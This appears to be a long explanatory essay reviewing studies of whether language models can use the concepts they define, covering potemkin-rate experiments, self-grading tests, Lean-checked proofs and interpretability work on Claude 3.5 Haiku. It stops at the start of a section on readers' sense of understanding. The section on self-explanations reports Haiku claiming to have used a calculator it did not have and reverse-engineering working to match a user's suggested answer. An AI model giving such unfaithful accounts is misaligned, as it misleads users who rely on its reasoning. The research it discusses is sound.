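In the best-known measurement of the explanation-use gap, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven language models define 32 concepts and then use them. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku. Nine came from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. The models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all came out in 2024 or early 2025.

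Each model defined each concept, and the researchers accepted 94.2% of the 224 definitions. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that required using the concept. In classification, it had to say whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, it had to write an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and containing the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change or complete a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

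Some failures were obvious. GPT-4o gave the correct rule for haikus, but when asked to complete the first line "___ man", it offered "Old", which makes a line of two syllables instead of five. Qwen2-VL defined the sunk cost fallacy correctly. When asked for a line that showed a writer committing it, the model wrote one in which the writer refuses to waste any more time on an argument, which is close to the opposite of the fallacy.

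### Reading the potemkin rates

Mancoridis and colleagues measure how often models misapply a concept after defining it correctly, and call this the potemkin rate. They report rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. A model could get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right by guessing, so they doubled that task's error rate to give guessing a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, because guessing would almost never produce a haiku. Models therefore failed 40% of the generation and editing attempts, which is a higher error rate than in classification, even though classification has the highest potemkin rate.

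The published version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall rate for classification as 0.44. This is probably a misprint, because the average of the seven models' rates can't be below the lowest one, 0.47.

The next table averages the seven models' rates within each domain, with the doubling removed.

| Domain | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
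|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at constructing them, and for psychological biases it was the other way round. The rows should look more alike if models had one general difficulty with using what they can define. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Some cells are also based on very few attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game, but each had at most nine attempts, one per concept.

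### Would people do better?

The experiment's most serious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people, since potemkins are supposed to be mistakes that people wouldn't make. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples they selected to show errors people would avoid. "Old man" is a convincing one. Another is GPT-4o's answer identifying an uncle and a nephew in a family made up of a mother, her two sons, her daughter and one son's wife, where nobody in the younger generation has a child.

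One sample task is to construct a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 takes two actions with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in a mixed one the players choose at random. Player 2 will choose at random only if both actions have the same average payoff. Suppose Player 2 gets a payoff of *a* for matching Player 1's first action, *b* for matching the second, and nothing otherwise. Then 0.3*a* must equal 0.7*b*, which works if *a* is 7 and *b* is 3. Player 1's probabilities therefore depend on Player 2's payoffs, but a student who can recite the definition could easily adjust Player 1's payoffs by mistake. A 71% failure rate on problems like this may reflect their difficulty more than a gap peculiar to models.

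The extra conditions give a model more ways to fail. For literary techniques, they could include using no adjectives or starting every sentence with a verb, so a model could apparently write a good analogy and still fail because it used an adjective.

The correct answers in the psychology tasks are open to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. The majority vote became the correct answer, even when the split was two to one. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answer follows from the numbers, but 41% of the posts. The model may be worse at applying psychological definitions, or it may often have given the same answer as the outvoted psychologist. Knowing how often the psychologists disagreed would help separate these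 explanations and supply part of the missing human comparison.

Another objection is that a definition alone is too weak a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by also requiring correct answers to some classification questions. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. By this standard, models understood 19% of concepts when the keystone was the definition alone and 40% when it also included four classification questions. They call the improvement modest, but ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that got 91% of such questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all ten right only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

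The same arithmetic suggests that the mistakes were not scattered at random. If they had been, with 27.5% of answers wrong, models would have got all ten answers right on only 4% of concepts (0.725¹⁰), not 19%. Part of the difference arises because this analysis left out models that did no better than chance. The rest suggests that a model could use some concepts well and others badly, and that its definitions did not show which. Four classification questions were noticeably better at showing this.

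### When a model marks its own answers

A model that fails to use a concept may have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or it may contradict itself. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall, and the reported incoherence score of 0.22 is twice that rate. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in about half of the game theory cases, which is the rate expected by chance. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and even lower for o3-mini, both of which were trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

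A model that contradicts itself must have made at least one mistake, but it can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on only 8% of its game theory examples, yet failed every time it had to construct a game under extra conditions. Either it had consistent misconceptions or the extra conditions made the task too hard for it. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same idea, which fits GPT-4o's results much better than Gemini's.

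They then built an automated test that needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them and grades each answer in a fresh query. It also rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error and grades that version. The grades should be "correct" for the original answers and "incorrect" for the altered ones. They differed from this in 31% of cases, and doubling that rate gives 0.62.

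Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They reason that an unexpected grade means either the answer or the grade was wrong, so the model has misunderstood something. A wrong answer with a wrong grade looks like success, so the true rate should be higher than the measured rate.

This reasoning does not support a figure of 0.62. Let *a* be the share of answers that are not what the instructions asked for, because an original answer is wrong or an altered one is still right. Let *j* be the share of grades that are wrong, and *d* the share of unexpected grades. Every unexpected grade requires at least one of these mistakes, so

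d ≤ a + j

With *d* at 0.31, at least 31% of the cases contain a mistake somewhere. But *a* and *j* could both be much lower, since the larger of them need only be 15.5%. If they were equal and independent, 19% each would be enough. A model that answered every question correctly but misgraded 31% of the answers would also score 0.62.

In the paper's own example, Claude wrote a question in which someone says that their father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two of you are third cousins, since the children of two brothers are first cousins, the grandchildren are second cousins, and the great-grandchildren are third cousins. It then graded that answer as incorrect.

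Even the plain 31% is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, and the instructions allow other causes. The grader is supposed to accept an answer only if its reasoning is also completely correct, so it could reject a right answer over one imprecise sentence. The errors are supposed to be so subtle that a model may change something harmless instead. And a grader that accepted everything would misgrade all the altered answers, which are half of the total, and would score 1 however well it understood the concept. Gemini's score of 0.86 could therefore come largely from lenient grading.

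Across the nine models, the correlation between scores on the automated test and the self-contradiction test is about −0.5. If both tests measured how coherent a model's ideas are, models should do well or badly on both. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the correlation doesn't support the idea that the tests measure the same weakness.

The experiment still shows that models of that generation often defined a concept correctly and then made elementary mistakes when using it. It is unknown how much more often they did so than people.

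### Whether explaining or using comes out ahead

No one appears to have published a retest of the 32 concepts on models from 2026. The closest recent result is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on newly defined word senses, which makes it unlikely that the best current models would still misclassify more than a quarter of simple examples. Several related studies help show how much the size of the gap depends on the test.

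In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had a model write a detailed explanation of a topic and then multiple-choice questions about what it had written. The model later answered those questions without seeing the explanation. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 280 topics from the 14 subject categories of the MMLU-Pro exam. The models generally did worse on their own questions than on the exam.

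The comparison is a loose test of whether a model can use its own explanation, because the questions differed from the exam's and may have been harder. The model also wrote the answer key, so a mistake in the key could make a right answer count as wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro noticed that scores dropped most where a model had done best on the exam, and suggested that surface accuracy had been hiding shallow comprehension. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.36.

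Their consistency test is more informative. They reworded each question three times and scored the answers with the formula 1 − (*u* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of versions and *u* the number of different answers. The average ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores look better than they are, because the lowest possible score with four versions is 0.25. Each additional different answer lowers the score by 0.25, so with an average of 0.85, Gemini may have given more than one answer to as many as 60% of the questions.

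Models can also do better at using an idea than at explaining it. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 recent Chinese expressions, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" in Mandarin. The models had to define each expression and then use it, for example by choosing the sentence it belonged in. Every model scored higher overall on the use tasks. Kimi-K2.5, the best model, got 67.74% of the definitions and 81.94% of the use tasks right.

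Most of these use tasks were multiple choice, which helps explain the reversal. When a model had to produce an answer, the gap between explaining and using could reappear. Some writers split a Chinese character into its parts and write them as separate characters. Kimi-K2.5 correctly defined 19 of 23 such expressions but restored the original character in only 13 of 22. Models that failed often gave a phrase with the same meaning instead. The numbers are rough because there were so few items, but the mistake is informative because knowing what an expression means is enough to paraphrase it but not to restore the character.

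Unlike the potemkin study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) has a human standard for both halves of its test. It compares 21 models with people on the same 93 words. Again, the models did much better when the test gave them the relevant idea. They reached 78.4% of a ceiling set by human answers when they rated how strongly each word related to a named dimension, such as emotion, but 31.8% when they had to come up with a concept's properties unaided.

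A study of picture puzzles adds a case in which the explanation is the part that goes wrong. In *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models images that encode Chinese idioms. One idiom means seeing an enemy in every bush and tree, and its characters include those for grass, wood and soldier. Its image shows a strawberry, whose Chinese name contains "grass", and soldiers' helmets. A monk in the image stands for "wood" because monks beat a hollow block called a wooden fish.

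GPT-5.5 solved this puzzle and explained both indirect links when it had to find the idiom itself. When Wang and colleagues supplied the idiom and asked only for the explanation, the model recognised the same objects but derived both grass and wood from the strawberry. It left out the monk and gave the idiom's usual meaning instead. The explanation was fluent, and a reader who knew the idiom might not notice that the monk had no role in it. Knowing the answer seems to have made it easy for the model to write a plausible explanation without working through the picture.

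This is one worked example, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often it happens. They also describe the opposite case, a puzzle that none of the ten models solved, although the strongest models explained its links correctly once they had the answer. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 found 35.7% of the idioms from the image alone and 87.3% when it could choose from four options. No group of people attempted the same puzzles.

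### Finding a fault and fixing it

Chacón Sartori had a model tune two computer systems and explain each change, which came closer to testing mechanistic understanding than asking about haikus and idioms, which have no working parts. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read measurements, stated what it thought was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the new measurements. Chacón Sartori counted the action as successful if performance improved, and the explanation as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

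One system was a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The model could choose among 12 ways to make the code run faster, such as having the compiler repeat the body of a loop so that the processor checks less often whether to stop. The model could see only rough indicators of activity inside the processor. The other system was a small neural network learning to recognise images. The model chose among 24 changes to the training settings, or hyperparameters, and could directly see the network's error and how sharply training was adjusting its internal numbers.

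| System | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that held up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In one compiler test, the model attributed an improvement to fewer cache misses, which happen when the processor doesn't find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. While tuning the network, the model correctly found that changing the training method had made learning unstable. It then turned on gradient clipping, a standard remedy, and the network's error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

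Chacón Sartori thinks that the difference between the systems lies in how much of the cause the model can observe. He expresses this as an observability gap:

Gap(C, O) = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

C stands for the true causes and O for what the model can observe. The entropy H(C) is the initial uncertainty about the causes, and the mutual information I(O; C) is how much of that uncertainty the observations remove. If a machine has four equally likely faults, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. A warning light that narrows the faults down to two removes 1 bit, so the gap is 0.5. A light that identifies the exact fault brings the gap to 0, and one that flashes at random leaves it at 1.

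On his account, a model facing a large gap uses rules of thumb from its training. These often work for compilers, where programmers have decades of shared experience, but the model's explanation of why they work may be wrong. When the gap is small, the model can identify the cause from the measurements but still has to choose a remedy. The account is plausible, but Chacón Sartori doesn't calculate the gap for either system. He only classifies one as hard to observe and the other as easy, so he has stated his idea as a formula but not yet tested it.

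The two systems also differ in the number of available actions, the reliability of the advice in the training text, and the difficulty of the task. Chacón Sartori accepts that two domains show that the pattern can occur but not how common it is. The swing from +31 to −30 is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. His test statistic matches the value for two groups of ten observations with no overlap, so the comparison may rest on very few runs.

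A supplementary experiment on the compiler task, which varied how many past rounds the model could see, produced more troubling results. The model's actions succeeded on average 33.3% of the time at best and 20.0% with the longest history, far below the headline 72%. If 33.3% were the right figure for the main experiment, the model's explanations would have held up more often than its actions succeeded in both domains, and there would be no reversal between them. The supplementary experiment may have used different programs or a stricter standard, but Chacón Sartori does not reconcile the numbers.

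He also argues that models lack what philosophers call a basing relation, meaning that their actions aren't based on what they have correctly understood. His own example of a failed remedy suggests otherwise. Gradient clipping limits the spikes the model had diagnosed, so the action followed sensibly from the explanation, even though it didn't work. Similarly, a doctor can identify a disease correctly and prescribe the usual drug, and the drug can still fail. To show that an explanation had no influence on an action, one would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed too.

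### Proofs that a machine has checked

The strongest evidence against a general inability to use ideas comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone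 through and understood it.

Lean is a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however well the argument reads. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for the first 40 whole numbers, starting from 0. A confident paragraph about this pattern could persuade a careless reader that it holds for every whole number from 0 upwards. Lean would not accept any proof of that claim, because *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

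Such a proof avoids the main problem with definitions, which a model may have memorised. No training text contained a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so the system had to combine definitions and earlier theorems in a new way, and a single misuse would have broken the argument. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 200-step proof right, independently of the others, its chance of making no mistakes is about one in 29,000. At 99% per step, it is still only 13%. A system that finds long proofs must therefore make very few mistakes or be good at finding and repairing them.

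*AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well models can write advanced mathematics in Lean. In 216 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol called the service that compiles the Lean code an average of 24 times per run, and Gemini 3.7 Flash called it 88 times. A certificate records only the successful version, so it shows what the model can do with a checker that catches its mistakes, not that the model's first attempt can be trusted. But needing correction is not a sign that someone doesn't understand the subject, since mathematicians also depend on colleagues and referees to find their errors.

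Famous proofs are also selected because they succeeded, while benchmarks include failures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 201 of the 341 tasks in *AutoformBench*, or 58.9%. When set to reason less before answering, it completed 114, or 33.4%. Reducing reasoning lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 52.5% to 39.9% but made little difference to Claude Fable 5's. Some failures in older experiments may therefore have come from too little room to reason rather than a lack of ability. In the question about the missing side of a triangle, for instance, GPT-4o was told to reply with a single number.

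These results make it very hard to maintain that models only ever reproduce explanations. They do not show that a model can use every concept it can define, since it may be excellent at algebra and poor at scansion. A Lean certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions someone wrote down, but a person has to check that those definitions express the question people cared about. This is one reason the experts' reading of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof adds something to the certificate.

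The same limitation is much more serious for physical mechanisms. In mathematics, the premises are given, but someone explaining a bicycle has to get them right first. Given a precise description of the parts, Lean could confirm that a chain looped around both wheels would have to stretch when the rider steers, but not that the chain on a real bicycle goes around only the back wheel. In the compiler experiment, the model's reasoning from cache misses to a faster program was orderly, but it failed because the cache misses had not changed.

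Skill at proofs may not carry over to machines either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed most of the Lean tasks, earned no credit on the path-following designs in *MechBench*. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests differ in difficulty and in the tools they allow. A fairer one would let the model test its designs in a physics simulator as often as it can test a proof in Lean. But the simulator would rule out only the designs that fail under its assumptions about friction, wear and bending, and an engineer would still have to build the machine to check those assumptions.

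## Comparing explanations with what happens inside the model

A use task shows whether a model can apply an idea, but not how the model arrives at its answer. Researchers who look inside models study two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a model that can describe a mechanism, such as how a disease causes its symptoms, contains and uses anything that corresponds to that mechanism. The second is whether a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is true.

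### Tracing an answer and testing the trace

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrived at particular answers. They considered the model's neurons hard to read, because a single neuron often takes part in several seemingly unrelated functions, so they trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million units called features. A feature often represents one recognisable concept, and researchers name it by looking at the passages of text that activate it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed the tools on a simpler 18-layer model.

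For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They then remove the minor contributions and group related features to produce a map called an attribution graph. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

Such a map is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the imitation. A Texas feature might also be active only because Dallas came up, without affecting the answer. To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento", which would not happen if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas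 and Austin. The map also included a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to have used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### A diagnosis that was not in the prompt

In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

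Haiku appears to have produced these answers by identifying a disease, rather than only from words that often appear together. The features for pregnancy and high blood pressure strongly activated features for pre-eclampsia, a word that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

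Haiku's written rationale also named pre-eclampsia, so its explanation roughly matched the traced path. But the path only connects the disease with its signs and includes nothing about how pre-eclampsia raises blood pressure or disturbs vision. It is therefore evidence that the model made an intermediate diagnosis, but not that it understands the disease's mechanism.

The evidence was less clear in the next case, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku recommended asking about chest pain, and its rationale mentioned both heart failure and more urgent heart conditions. Asking about chest pain helps tell these apart, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the map whether Haiku had compared how likely it was in each. The features for the urgent conditions received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The rationales in the two cases are about equally convincing,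 so a doctor could not tell from reading them which had better support inside the model.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two pathways at once. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so only one of them, 95, lies within five of 92. The method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

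When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, adding 6 and 9 first, then carrying the 1. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, since Haiku did combine 6 and 9, but the tracing found no sign of a carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that did not teach it to describe its method.

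Although Haiku's account of how it added was false, Haiku could do more than recite sums. It had a reusable way of adding, which it applied even when nobody had asked for a sum. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

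### What the tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These cases show that certain processes occur in Haiku, but not how common they are. Haiku was also a lightweight model for its time, and today's much more capable models may add numbers or diagnose illnesses differently.

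The imitation network only approximates the model, and the researchers put the differences into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention, the part of the model that brings information forward from earlier words, as given, so a map can omit why the model used one part of a prompt and ignored another. Some effects appeared only when the researchers changed features by far more than those features vary in normal use.

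For these reasons, a map is better evidence that a step happened than that a step didn't happen. The experiments give good reason to believe that Haiku used an estimate and a last digit, but weaker reason to believe that nothing resembling a carry happened anywhere in the model.

### One circuit for many sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more general addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, which suggested that the model might instead move six places around it.

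The model represents a sum *s* as positions on several circles at once. On a circle with period *T*, the position is the angle

2π*s*/*T*

with *T* equal to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One circle alone is ambiguous. On the circle with period 5, for example, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with period 20 separates these numbers.

28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, perform most of this computation for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other neurons to zero instead left it at 86%.

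Feucht and colleagues also copied the model's internal state from a question about months into a plain addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model output the sum that gives the month, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. The extra 100 makes sense because 100 is a multiple of every period, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles.

The same technique can show which step led to a wrong answer. The model failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, but in 63% of trials with failed questions, the copied state produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June. An examiner who saw only the answer might conclude that the model couldn't add.

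The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. The model contains a circular representation of the months but doesn't use it to do the addition, so finding a representation inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to produce the answer.

### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has a single mechanism for each task. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They searched for a circuit, here meaning a small set of connections that can do the task with all the others switched off. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections.

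Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and got every sentence right, yet they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit. A suppression test that changes nothing is therefore hard to interpret, because the suppressed part may not matter or the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

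Chen and colleagues argue that no connection is indispensable, even in a core of three connections that gets 86.7% of sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model depends on the core more than their claim suggests. Switching off the rest of the model shows what a circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it contributes when the whole model is running.

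Two circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but each kind also worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained other small networks to follow two separate rules, and the method distinguished them.

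Both studies make it harder to judge a model's self-explanation. If a model has several methods that could each produce the answer, an explanation that doesn't match the method a researcher traced might still match another one. To call the explanation false, a researcher has to show that the method it describes played no real part in producing the answer.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

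A model can also predict a physical system well without having learned the law behind it. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses cannot, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

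Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet, which should be enough for a network that had learned Newton's law to predict the force in other cases. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

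Their method, called an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from very little data. The board game Othello gives a simple example, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers label each possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled sequences and test it on others. They calculate two scores:

- respecting state = P(same output | same board)
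- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same output | different boards)

A network that always outputs 1 gets a perfect first score but zero on the second, so a network must do well on both. The networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which was all that their original training in predicting the next move had required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every interval its own token. The network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours and learned only a rough map of space. It therefore lacked an accurate measure of distance, which made a law that depends on distance very hard to find.

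Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. With a short one, it developed internal representations of force. An approximate formula for a planet's next position shows why:

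**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − GM(Δ*t*)² **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δ*t* is the time between observations and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute the gravity term, but one given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the curve instead.

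The reply shows that transformers can learn about forces. But the researchers already knew that Newton's law depends only on a system's present state, and they chose a restriction that suited it. The simplified orbits they used to test continuous coordinates also keep the sun's mass constant, so a network trained on them can't learn how gravity depends on mass. The original test also required a network to use a force for a new task, not just represent it.

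A similar dispute concerns taxi routes in Manhattan. In 2024, Vafa and others trained a network to predict a taxi's next turn. It nearly always chose legal turns, but its mistakes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it had not learned the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the network and traced the mistakes to a mechanism that failed to keep track of the taxi's position. Either explanation would account for the wrong routes, but a developer would have a different fault to fix.

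These networks learned from coordinates or turns alone, so they are only indirect evidence about language models, whose training data also includes physics textbooks. But they show that neither accurate predictions nor scattered mistakes are enough to tell whether a network has learned the underlying structure.

### Whether a model can report its own process

Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanations of its own output do not describe the process that produced it. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still an exoplanation. Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real. It replied that the cases were real and could be found in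 legal databases.

The strong form of this argument assumes that the model has no access to the process that produced its answer. That is doubtful for a transformer, because attention can carry forward information from the internal activity at earlier words. When Haiku described how it had added 36 and 59, the activity that produced "95" could in principle have influenced the description. The false account of carrying the 1 shows that this access, if it existed, did not produce an accurate report, but it doesn't rule out a model giving one.

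A model's written reasoning can be accurate in some cases and false in others. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Haiku worked through a calculation before answering.

| Calculation | What Haiku wrote | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A correct calculation | Haiku did the calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, and Haiku had no calculator |
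| The same cosine times 5, with the user suggesting 4 | That the cosine was 0.8 | Haiku divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

The last case is the most worrying because 0.8 is close to the true value of about 0.76 (in radians), so the working looks reasonable. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

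*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. The paper describes tests of faithfulness that don't require access to the inside of a model. One test swaps the order of the answer options. When a model was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence, it changed its answer after the swap and gave a new reason about football. Another test cuts the written reasoning short or adds mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The reasoning could still be correct, just as a student who has memorized an answer can still write out correct steps.

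Sarkar accepts that many users need help judging an answer more than they need a faithful account of how the model produced it. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula, for example, wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right. Agarwal and colleagues say that which kind of explanation matters more depends on the use, and that a doctor relying on a diagnosis needs a faithful one.

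This reply is useful when the user can check the reasons independently. It is less useful to the user who suggested 4, who wanted a second opinion but got their own answer back, with working that made it look confirmed. Knowing where the answer came from would have helped that user more than a plausible reason for it.

There is some evidence that models can detect something about their own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that are active by default and lead it to reply that it can't answer. When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features suppressed these default features. For Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, the default features stayed active and Haiku declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random.

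Haiku's statements about its knowledge therefore depend partly on an internal signal, but that signal may only track whether a name is familiar. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name and so treated the question as one it could answer. The 2026 finding that models' confidence reflects a general tendency more than knowledge of a subject also suggests caution.

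A stronger test of introspection would change how a model reaches an answer and check whether its account changes too. For example, researchers could suppress Haiku's last-digit pathway, so that it had to rely on its estimate, and then ask how it had added 36 and 59. Haiku should report that it had estimated if it could observe its own process, but would probably still describe carrying the 1 if it was reciting a textbook method.

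## What AI explanations do to a reader's sense of understanding

A false self-explanation misleads readers about the model. An explanation can also make readers overestimate their own understanding, so that they think they know how a zip works when they couldn't explain it. Several experiments have measured how well people think they understand something after a search engine, a chatbot or a video has explained it to them. Only some also tested whether people were right.

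### Searching for explanations online

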